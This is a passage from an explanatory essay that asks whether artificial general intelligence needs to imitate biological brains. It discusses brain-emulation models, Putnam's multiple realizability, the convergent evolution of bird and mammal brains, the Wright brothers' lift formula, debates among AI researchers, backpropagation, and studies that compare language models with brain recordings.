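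Part of the model is common to all the mice, so adapting it to a new mouse mostly means fitting the part that links it to that animal's neurons. The Debrief reports that four minutes of new recordings were sometimes enough, and that the model predicted activity 25 to 46% better than earlier ones. (This gain is relative, so if an older model's predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the real responses, the new model's would have 0.63 to 0.73.) The model also predicted responses to new kinds of images and inferred neurons' locations and types, although nobody had trained it to do either.

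Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, does something similar for people at a much coarser scale. It predicts functional MRI responses to pictures, sounds and language, and Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of scans.

Neuroscientists disagree about what such models are good for. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in them. In *The Journal of Neuroscience* that November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires modelling the body.

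One reason for doubt is that a trained network may have millions of adjustable numbers, and a list of them is no easier to understand than the brain. *Why neural foundation models work*, an essay in The Transmitter, contrasts this with Newton's laws, which someone can use to show a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. Its author wonders whether anyone will find such a compact description inside these networks, or whether the networks will remain "incredible prediction machines".

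A predictive model can still help researchers find explanations, because they can run experiments on it that would take too long on an animal. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues used an earlier model of this type to design images that should most excite particular neurons in mice. When they showed the mice these images, the neurons responded more strongly than they did to images based on standard theory. The model revealed preferences that researchers could then try to explain, although it didn't explain them itself.

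The argument about the body is harder to answer with better predictions. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* points out that a brain receives information only through sense organs and acts only through muscles, and that the way an animal moves determines what it senses next. A model that predicts responses to a film can't affect the film, so it could be very accurate and still leave out how a mouse uses its eyes to find food. Adding a body doesn't settle the matter either, since the worm's network was able to control a fly's body.

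The mouse model predicts how one part of the brain responds to what the animal sees. It has no goals, memories of past meals or ability to act, so it doesn't do what a mouse does. That limitation matters even to an engineer who doesn't care whether a model explains anything, provided it works.

### Copying as a route to AGI

These models count against the strongest version of Landgrebe and Smith's claim. A fly's brain takes in energy, changes with experience and responds to context, just as a human brain does, yet a model with one adjustable number predicted the results of most of the experiments its makers tried. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that this is a partial model of two simple behaviours. Nobody has adequately modelled everything a fly, or even a worm, does.

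Because of the same gap, copying the brain looks like a slow way to reach AGI. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and nobody has shown that any of the worm or whole-brain fly models learns from experience as the animal does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. More money and staff could therefore speed up progress a great deal, but the group's plan to start with small animals would still take time.

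Modellers have also used training to fill in what they couldn't measure. Lappalainen and colleagues trained the settings that the fly's connectome didn't show, and Zhao and colleagues tuned the worm's synapses. If human emulations develop in the same way, their builders will need both a scan and a powerful method for training what the scan leaves out. Engineers who want a capable machine that needn't resemble anyone's brain can use the training method without the scan.

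A brain scan might still be useful to AI researchers. In a model of the fly's visual system, using the real wiring led training towards the solution that had evolved in the fly. A map of human cortex might do the same for abilities that machines learn slowly or unreliably. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that studying brains might also make AI safer, because people cope well with unfamiliar conditions and explore the world safely, and AI could imitate them. Neither use requires researchers to copy a whole brain first.

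## The argument that intelligence does not depend on biological mechanisms

Engineers who train a machine without a brain scan assume that intelligence doesn't have to work the way it does in a brain. The usual argument for this is short:

1. Intelligence is a capacity, so whether a system has it depends on what the system can do.
2. Different mechanisms can produce the same capacity.
3. So a machine could be intelligent without working as a brain does, and copying the brain is one route to AGI but not a requirement.

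The conclusion follows only if the second premise is true of intelligence in particular. A pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time, but that doesn't show that anything except a brain can reason.

Searle objected to the first premise. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of thinking to think. Rapaport replies that an emulation can be the real thing when it reproduces information. For example, a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. Proofs and translations are like sums, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

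### Putnam's octopus

Hilary Putnam made the second premise famous in a 1967 paper. At the time, some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Putnam pointed out that if pain were one particular physical and chemical state, then every mammal, reptile, octopus or alien that feels pain would have to be in that state. He admitted that evolution might have produced the same state each time, as it produced similar eyes in octopuses and mammals, but he thought this an ambitious hypothesis. A single mental state with different physical bases in two species, such as hunger in a mammal and an octopus, would refute the theory.

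Putnam later gave a simpler example. A board has a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A cube-shaped peg measuring 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its diagonal is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches. This explanation works for any rigid material, and listing the positions of all the peg's atoms would not improve it. Putnam thought that good explanations of behaviour likewise do not depend on what the brain is made of.

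Two objections make the premise harder to apply. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had described mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes it look as if one mental state has many physical bases. If both were described at the same level of detail, the brains of different species may turn out to do much the same thing. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design remove corks in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to how they work, whereas a corkscrew with levers works differently from one without.

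Shapiro's distinction matters to engineers. If silicon differs from neurons only as aluminium differs from steel, a machine could be intelligent, but its builders might still have to discover the brain's design. They can ignore that design only if other designs work too. Putnam came to favour the more liberal view that they do. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he gave up his earlier theory that mental states are states of a program, partly because he thought different programs could produce the same mental state.

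### Turing on continuous brains and digital machines

Turing had dealt with a particular case in 1950. Nerve impulses vary continuously, while a digital computer moves between separate states, so one might expect that a computer could never imitate a nervous system. Turing replied by discussing a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solved equations with rotating shafts and gave slightly inexact answers. Asked for the value of π, a digital computer could imitate it by choosing an answer at random with these probabilities:

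| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The answers average 3.1406, close to the true value of about 3.1416, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell which machine had given them. The digital computer wouldn't reproduce a particular analyser's exact errors, but it would make errors of the same kind. As with the two sorting programs, the difference in mechanism isn't visible in the results. However, Turing's example doesn't show how to write a program that imitates a person.

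Turing also thought that people made too much of the fact that brains and computers both use electricity. In the 1830s, Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer that would have run entirely on gears and levers, and it could in principle have done the same calculations as an electronic one.

Rapaport quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as saying, "I don't care about biology. I care about intelligence." The wording paraphrases a remark that another AI researcher, Selmer Bringsjord, overheard. McCarthy did write, in an introduction to the field, that AI need not confine itself to methods found in biology. These remarks describe what he was trying to build, but they aren't evidence that he could build it without copying biology.

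### Crows without a neocortex

One way to test the second premise is to compare animals with different brains. The human neocortex, which most neuroscientists consider essential to reasoning and language, has six layers of neurons. Birds have nothing that looks like it. Their neurons sit in clusters, and a century ago anatomists concluded that birds acted mostly by reflex.

Experiments have since shown otherwise. In an invisible displacement test, for example, an experimenter puts food in a cup, moves the cup behind a screen and secretly leaves the food there. The animal then sees the empty cup and has to infer where the food is. According to *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks*, great apes are the only non-human primates for which there is compelling evidence of success, but most of the parrots and members of the crow family tested can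 pass. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) trained crows to pick the odd shape out of six. The crows immediately applied this to four-sided figures, and did better when the figures had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry, although nobody had trained them to notice these properties.

*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) compares the abilities of crows and parrots with those of chimpanzees. The birds' brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. Part of the explanation is that birds pack their neurons tightly, so a parrot or songbird has on average about twice as many as a primate with a brain of the same weight. *Cognition without Cortex* (Güntürkün and Bugnyar, 2016) had concluded that advanced cognition can't require the specific architecture of the cortex.

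The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and biologists have long disagreed about how much of their brain circuitry comes from it. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes the dispute. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten found that circuits in the bird brain's dorsal ventricular ridge resembled those of the mammalian neocortex and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different places, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

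Three studies published together in *Science* in February 2025 tried to settle the matter. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues injected chick embryos with a chemical that cells build into their DNA when they divide, which marked the neurons that formed around the time of the injection. They did this to learn when three kinds of neuron form: those that receive signals from the senses, those that combine the signals, and those that send the results to the rest of the brain.

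The finished circuits in the chick's ridge and the mouse's cortex are much alike, but they develop differently. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, whereas in mice they form after some other cortical neurons. The last neurons to form in a mouse's cortex combine signals, while the last ones in the part of the chick's ridge that the researchers examined play no part in the circuit. The ridge also grows from a region of the embryo that in mammals mostly produces an area that handles smell and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) quotes Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, who compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

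In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) recorded which genes were active in individual chicken cells and looked for similar cells in mice and reptiles. In their 2024 preprint, they reported data from 91,829 chicken cells and sorted the neurons among them into 109 inhibitory and 120 excitatory groups. Nearly all the broader types of inhibitory neuron had a clear counterpart in mice. The excitatory neurons matched in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but many of those elsewhere had diverged.

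In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. They also found that inhibitory neurons were very similar across species and that excitatory neurons were similar to varying degrees. As in the other two studies, the closest match was between one region of the bird brain and the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

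### What the birds leave open

How independent the evolution was depends partly on which structures count as inherited from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues count only those that also develop in the same way, but they acknowledge that other biologists give more weight to the genes active in mature cells. Quanta Magazine asked three experts whether Karten or Puelles had been right. One favoured Puelles, another thought the results fitted Karten better, and the third said both were right.

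But two animals could independently evolve circuits that work in the same way, and these studies suggest that something like this happened in birds and mammals. The bird evidence shows that intelligence at the level of an ape doesn't need six layers or the particular excitatory neurons that mammals have, but it doesn't show that such intelligence is possible without this kind of circuit. Bechtel and Mundale's objection applies here, since bird and mammal brains look different in fine detail but similar in outline. The 2025 *NSF Workshop Report* on animal intelligence describes evidence that parts of the bird brain have something like layers and columns, so the resemblance may even extend to the layers.

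Someone who thinks AGI must imitate the brain could therefore cite the same birds. If evolution produced similar circuits twice, perhaps few other designs work. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that four features that smart birds and mammals evolved separately may be "hard to replace": large numbers of neurons that combine information, an area like the prefrontal cortex (which is involved in planning), a rich supply of dopamine to such areas, and a similar way of holding information briefly in mind. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution, told Quanta Magazine that there are limited ways to make an intelligent vertebrate brain.

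However, these limits may apply only to brains made of neurons. Such a brain has to grow from an embryo, run on very little power and use slow signals, and computer chips have none of these constraints. Octopuses solve puzzles and unscrew jars with brains organised very differently from ours, but they use neurons too. All known intelligent animals do, so we can only test whether anything else would work by using machines.

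### What aeroplanes took from birds

The aeroplane is the standard example of a machine that shares an ability with animals but not their mechanism, although its inventors did study birds. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the lift of curved surfaces modelled on birds' wings, published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* in 1889 and made about 2,000 glides before he died in a crash. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards regained their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and he and his brother Orville built wings that could twist.

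The Wrights also left out many features of birds. A bird's flapping wings both hold it up and push it forward. In 1799 the English inventor George Cayley had sketched a machine that separated these jobs, with fixed wings for lift and something else to propel it. The Wrights used a petrol engine and propellers to push their plane forward, and it had no feathers.

What they needed was a way to work out how much a wing would lift. Engineers of their time used a formula of this kind:

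lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *S* is the wing's area in square feet, *V* is the speed of the air in miles per hour, *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is a constant that gives the lift in pounds. None of these quantities is specific to birds. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005, but the Wrights' gliders produced less lift than this value predicted, and they worked out a value of about 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet at 25 miles per hour with *C* at 0.5, the old value gives 469 pounds and the new one 309. They then measured *C* for many small model wings in a wind tunnel.

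The analogy with flight is weakest here, because nobody has a comparable formula for intelligence. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a language model's errors in predicting text will fall as the model grows, but not which design will cope with any unfamiliar problem. But the Wrights flew in 1903, before physicists had a satisfactory theory of why wings produce lift, by relying on careful measurements and an agreed test of success.

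An aeroplane can't land on a twig or heal a broken wing, but people accept that it flies because they don't count those abilities as part of flying. They agree much less about what counts as part of intelligence. The analogy between flight and intelligence is also convincing only because aeroplanes exist. It shows that an ability can have more than one mechanism, but someone in 1850 who doubted that heavy machines could fly would have needed other evidence, and so does someone who doubts AGI.

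### Necessary, useful or irrelevant

Three claims about biology are easy to confuse. The first is that biology is necessary, so no machine can be generally intelligent unless it uses some mechanism of the brain. The second is that biology is useful, so studying brains will help engineers build a generally intelligent machine sooner. The third is that biology is irrelevant, so engineers lose nothing by ignoring it. The argument from different mechanisms, if sound, refutes only the claim that biology is necessary.

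Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded DeepMind, has made perhaps the best case that studying the brain is useful for building AI. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he and three colleagues argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs are likely to work. The human brain is the only existing proof that any design works, so it makes sense to look there.

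This doesn't make biology necessary, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are a billion possible designs, of which 1,000 work, or one in a million. Ten million of the designs resemble the brain, and 100 of those work. An engineer who tries only brain-like designs has a one in 100,000 chance of success on each try, ten times better than when searching all the designs, even though 900 of the 1,000 working designs are unlike the brain. Nobody knows the real numbers, and an engineer with another good way to narrow the search might not need to imitate the brain.

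Brooks, Hassabis, the biologist Dennis Bray and the computer scientist Amnon Shashua discussed the question in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, published in *Nature* in 2012 to mark the centenary of Turing's birth. Hassabis wanted AI researchers to study the brain's algorithms but not necessarily its cells. He hoped neuroscience would provide new ideas and evidence that existing methods could be part of a general system.

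The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the exchange of ideas had become circular. Turing had modelled his abstract computer on a person calculating with pencil and paper, neuroscientists had modelled the brain on the computer, and now engineers wanted to model computers on the brain. Brooks called this a cul-de-sac and hoped someone would find a different model.

Bray (2011), in *Brain vs. Machine*, saw every reason to be optimistic about machines performing human mental functions, but he thought whether they needed to copy biology depended on the aim. People who want ever more capable machines should use silicon, while people who want to reproduce a human brain, with its sense of self, should look for other materials. He considered it naive to represent a synapse, which contains hundreds of different proteins, by a single line of code. Trained networks have since done well at language with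 a single number in place of each synapse, but this doesn't contradict Bray, who was talking about reproducing a brain.

Shashua pointed out that signals in the brain travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly than in a processor. The brain makes up for this by doing many things at once, while a computer can search quickly through enormous amounts of data. A good method for one may therefore be a poor one for the other. He still thought understanding the brain's algorithms would help AI a great deal. None of the four claimed that a capable machine had to copy the brain.

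Steve Furber, who led the construction of a computer for simulating networks of neurons, came closer to that claim. BCS's *2015 Lovelace lecture computers and brains* (2015) reports that he thought AI had stalled because nobody understood natural intelligence, and that researchers had to return to the brain. He noted that no machine had convincingly passed Turing's test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Such short conversations are a limited test, but GPT-4.5 passed it even though its builders lacked the understanding of natural intelligence that Furber thought they needed.

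Hassabis still regards the brain as the best evidence that general intelligence is possible. In a public argument with the AI researcher Yann LeCun in December 2025, he described both human brains and today's large AI models as approximately Turing machines. On that view, the brain's material isn't what makes it a general learner.

### Hawkins and the principles of the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins, an inventor of handheld computers who turned to neuroscience, goes further in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), arguing that truly intelligent machines will have to work on the same principles as the neocortex. He thinks the neocortex consists of about 150,000 similar columns, each of which learns models of objects by tracking a sense organ's position as it moves over them. In his account, when someone touches a cup with several fingers, many columns produce possible identifications of the object, and the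 brain combines these in what is in effect a vote. But Hawkins doesn't want to copy neurons, or the older parts of the brain that produce fear and hunger.

Crows count against this claim if "neocortex" means the layered structure, which they lack. Hawkins could reply that he means the principles, which crows' brain circuits may also follow. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because someone has to identify machines that don't follow the principles and then show that they fail.

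Hawkins and his colleagues have begun to test the positive half of the claim with Monty, a program that learns household objects by moving a sensor over them. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty learns quickly and recognises the objects from new angles. This is evidence that the principles are useful for perception. To show that they are necessary, the researchers would need to find an ability that systems built on other principles can't acquire, but language models have acquired a wide range of abilities without anything like Hawkins's columns.

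### Zador and the skills of animals

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues from what animals can do at birth. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), he estimates how much information it would take to list the brain's connections. With 10¹¹ neurons, naming one of them takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little over 10¹¹. If each neuron has 1,000 connections, the whole list takes

10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

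The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is about 600,000 times too few to specify each connection in the brain. Genes must therefore contain compact rules for wiring it. Such rules let a newborn foal stand within hours. Zador concludes that animals owe much of their ability to evolution, and that AI researchers should look for similar rules instead of relying so heavily on learning.

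In 2023 Zador and 26 co-authors proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which researchers compare artificial animals with real ones. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They argue that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on such skills and added language and abstract reasoning only recently, so a machine with an animal's skills would be most of the way to human intelligence.

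But engineers needn't follow evolution's order. Chess programs beat world champions while robots still struggled to pick up the pieces, and GPT-6 Astra proved open conjectures without having an animal's physical skills. If AGI means ability at most intellectual tasks, it's hard to see why those skills have to come first. Zador and his co-authors have a better case if an AGI must also do physical work, such as mending a boiler or looking after a patient. Brooks defended a similar view in September 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argued that robots won't learn to use their hands skilfully by watching videos of people, because videos leave out touch, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. His objection is that data is missing, and engineers could supply it with artificial sensors.

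### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton is often cited against all these views. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Deep Blue won at chess by searching huge numbers of positions, although many researchers had hoped to teach a machine how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton advises researchers to rely on search and learning instead of building in their ideas about what minds contain.

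Brooks answered within days in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that successful image-recognition networks don't learn everything from data, because people built in an inductive bias that suits photographs. That design comes partly from biology, since Kunihiko Fukushima based a forerunner of these networks on studies of vision in cats. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks in general to a 1943 attempt to describe the nervous system mathematically. This history is good evidence that biology has been useful, but the networks succeeded only after engineers had greatly simplified the biology and added much more data and computing power.

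Sutton, too, thinks biology is relevant. Reinforcement learning, the field he helped to found, grew partly out of psychologists' studies of how animals learn from reward. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he criticised language models for imitating people instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and said that someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. That April, he and David Silver had argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that AI systems should learn mainly by acting in the world.

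Sutton agrees with Zador that AI researchers can learn from animals, but Zador wants to find the structure that evolution built in, while Sutton wants a general way of learning that needs as little built-in structure as possible. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by experiment. For instance, they could train two machines on the same tasks, one with wiring rules taken from animals and one without, and see whether the first machine's advantage disappears as both get more computing power.

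## How today's AI systems resemble brains and how they differ

Zador and Sutton disagree about how much AI researchers should borrow from animals, but today's systems already use some borrowed ideas. Engineers invented other ideas first, and neuroscientists later noticed something similar in the brain or are still looking for it.

### What came from biology

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nervous system in a way that led to artificial neural networks. According to Quanta Magazine, they argued that each brain cell works as a logic device that is either on or off, and that a network of such cells can do simple calculations with true and false statements. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt added learning with the perceptron, which adjusted its weights after each mistake.

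Convolutional networks, the kind that made image recognition work, also began with biology. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to a line at a particular angle in one place, and others to the same line anywhere in a small area. Fukushima's 1980 network, the Neocognitron, alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of similar design to read handwritten digits. Their network departed from biology by using the same weights at every position in the picture, since a brain has no known way to copy the strengths of its synapses from one patch of cortex to another.

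Reinforcement learning took one of its main ideas from psychologists, who by the 1970s thought that animals learn mainly from surprises, when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this idea into an algorithm that predicts future reward and corrects the prediction at each step by an error:

*δ* = *r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward that just arrived, and *V* is the reward predicted from a given moment onwards. Suppose a light comes on and a juice reward of 1 follows. Before learning, all predictions are 0, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the prediction rises to 1 when the light comes on. The error at the juice is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because nothing predicted the light. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

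Wolfram Schultz found this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. At first they fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the light instead, and if the juice failed to come, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out the match in 1997, years after the algorithm was developed. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues found a closer match. Dopamine neurons in mice seemed to encode different predictions of the same reward, some higher than others, much as in an algorithm that AI researchers had published in 2017.

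### Why neurons would struggle with backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight affects a network's error, did not come from the brain. In *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2022) describe it as one of the engineering solutions that researchers adopted when methods modelled on neurons performed badly. One of those methods was Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together, regardless of how that connection affects the network's final output.

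Backpropagation does take account of this, which is why neurons would find it hard to carry out. In the smallest possible example, an input *x* passes through a weight *w*₁ and then a weight *w*₂, so the output is *w*₂*w*₁*x*. Let *e* be the output minus the desired output, and let the error to reduce be *L* = ½*e*². Then

∂*L*/∂*w*₂ = *e* × *w*₁*x*

∂*L*/∂*w*₁ = *e* × *w*₂ × *x*

The correction to *w*₁ depends on *w*₂, the strength of a connection further along. If *x* and *e* are both 1 and *w*₂ is 2, the slope is 2 and *w*₁ should go down. If *w*₂ is −2, the slope is −2 and *w*₁ should go up. A synapse in the position of *w*₁ would need a signal for which direction to change in, but pulses normally travel one way along a nerve fibre and don't carry information back about the next synapse's strength. The brain could send errors back along separate fibres, but the strengths of those connections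 would have to keep matching the forward ones as they changed.

To train a network, a computer runs it forwards, stores the activity of every unit, then runs a separate calculation backwards using errors that can be positive or negative. It is also unclear how neurons could do this, since they have no obvious pause for a backward run and can't fire at a negative rate.

The brain may not need feedback connections that exactly match its forward ones. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights, and their networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually came to roughly match the random ones. Two years later Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and several related ones did much worse than backpropagation on the ImageNet photographs. Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued in 2020 that the cortex might still approximate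 backpropagation, using feedback to nudge neurons' activity and learning from the resulting changes. Nobody has shown that it does. Engineers have taught machines language and mathematics with a method that neuroscientists have not found in the brain and that brains may not use.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also came from engineering. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. They dropped the word-by-word processing of earlier networks partly so that chips could handle a whole passage in parallel. The transformer's "attention" step is a weighted average, though it shares a name with a human ability. In 2021 James Whittington and colleagues showed that a modified transformer resembles existing models of the hippocampus, so here too the biological comparison came afterwards. An ordinary transformer also stores separate numbers for each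 of the thousands of words it has just processed, which people can't do.

### Predicting brain activity from a model

Two systems built differently may still process information in similar ways, and researchers have tried to measure this directly. In the most cited study of language, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with recordings of people reading or listening. Their method has five steps:

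1. Record people's brain activity, by functional MRI or electrodes, while they take in some sentences.
2. Give a language model the same sentences and record the activity of its units.
3. On part of the data, find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best predicts the response at each point in the brain.
4. Use these weights to predict the responses to the remaining sentences, and calculate the correlation with the real ones.
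5. Divide by a ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation that anyone could get from such noisy data.

GPT2-xl, a large model for its time, scored close to 100% on two of the three sets of recordings and 32% on the other. These scores are percentages of a ceiling, which for one of the first two sets was a correlation of only 0.32. A score of 100% on that set therefore means accounting for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings (0.32² is about 0.10). Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain's language system works by prediction.

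Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that these results depended on how the data had been divided. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so the sentences before and after a test sentence were often in the training set. Brain recordings drift slowly, partly for reasons other than the words, so the response to the fourth sentence of a passage can be guessed from the responses to the third and fifth. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about language and gives similar numbers to sentences that are close together. With the random division, it predicted the brain recordings at least as well as GPT2-xl on all three datasets.

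When the researchers held out whole passages, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT2-xl's score also fell but stayed above the baseline's, so some of the match was real. Still, the position of words and the rate at which they arrived predicted the recordings about as well as trained models did. Schrimpf and colleagues had attributed the success of untrained networks to the transformer's design, but these two simple signals fully explained it. Hadidi and colleagues say that many other studies avoid these mistakes.

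Even when measured carefully, a high score shows that a model's activity contains information relevant to the brain's response, but not which parts of the model carry it (*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, 2026). *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) points out that the retina already contains all the information that the rest of the visual system uses. A clever enough method could recognise objects from the retina's signals, but this wouldn't make the retina a good model of the cortex.

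*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much stricter test. A model had to beat scrambled versions of itself, reproduce the way different parts of the brain relate to one another, and come near the level of agreement between brain recordings. No model passed any part of this test. However, only 35 of 414 comparisons gave even a positive raw correlation, far fewer than other studies suggest, so the data or the way Jia prepared them may partly explain the failures. In one set of recordings, people's brains also failed a version of the test when Jia used them as models of one another.

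### Whether more capable models look more like brains

If a generally intelligent machine had to work like a brain, we would expect models to become more like brains as they become more capable. For some years they did. In vision, networks that recognised objects better also better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. For language, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, compared 23 models with functional MRI data and found that similarity rose with model size and the amount of training data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes work in which prediction of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added the same amount to the score.

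More recent studies have found a plateau. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points in training. Schrimpf was one of the researchers, and this time they held out entire topics or stories. Similarity to the brain's language areas rose sharply, peaked after about 8 billion of the 300 billion tokens of training text, and then levelled off. The models learned most of their grammar in the same early period, but their knowledge of the world and their reasoning kept improving long after the similarity had stopped rising. Noise in the recordings can't fully explain the plateau, since the models were still below the ceiling it sets.

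In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using larger models and brain recordings of nine people listening to stories. A model with 3 billion weights predicted the listeners' brain activity as well as one with 14 billion, although both did better than one with 1.5 billion. Compressing the models made their grammar worse but usually didn't affect their predictions of brain activity.

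Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that image-recognition networks matched monkeys' neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, but less well as it rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies ImageNet photographs more accurately than people do, matched the neurons about as well as a small network from 2019. The most accurate networks also relied on parts of a picture that people don't consider important, such as the background. So a network doesn't have to be more brain-like to be highly accurate, though it can be made so by training. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the same features as people, the match with neurons improved.

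Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models did substantially worse on more than 200 language tasks than similar models without this constraint. This suggests that some of the information language models share with brains helps them understand language. It doesn't show that a machine has to process this information as a brain does, and the training may have damaged the models in other ways.

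The plateau has several possible explanations. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models only with the brain's language areas. People with damage to these areas can lose language and still reason or do mathematics, so a model's reasoning may resemble activity elsewhere in the brain. The measurements may also be too crude. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that rankings of vision models by their similarity to brains are not robust and distinguish poorly between models. These studies also leave out the most capable systems, whose internal activity companies rarely let outsiders record. Someone could also argue that a machine needs only one or two of the brain's features and that the models already have them. That is compatible with a plateau, but anyone making this argument would have to say which features. The evidence still counts against the simpler idea that machines become capable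 by becoming steadily more like brains.

### Whether different networks converge

A machine might also come to resemble a brain without anyone intending it, because both have to deal with the same world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their internal representations become more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's image of people who see only the shadows of reality, because they viewed pictures and text as similar shadows of one world.

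A representation here is the list of numbers that a network produces for an input. The numbers from two networks can't be compared directly, so researchers compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For example, one network's three nearest neighbours for a photograph of a dog might be a wolf, a fox and a cat, and another's might be a wolf, a fox and a horse. Two out of three match, so the overlap is 0.67. Huh and colleagues averaged such scores over many pictures and their captions, using ten neighbours for each. The overlap between vision and language models rose with the models' ability but reached only about 0.16. With a thousand pairs, chance would give about 0.01, so the overlap was well above chance but far from complete.

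Some results extend the idea to brains. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* compares the brain responses of people viewing photographs with a language model's representations of the photographs' captions. Representations of whole captions matched the brain responses better than an average of the representations of their separate words, so the match involves more than a list of the objects in the picture. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models "overwhelming", but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

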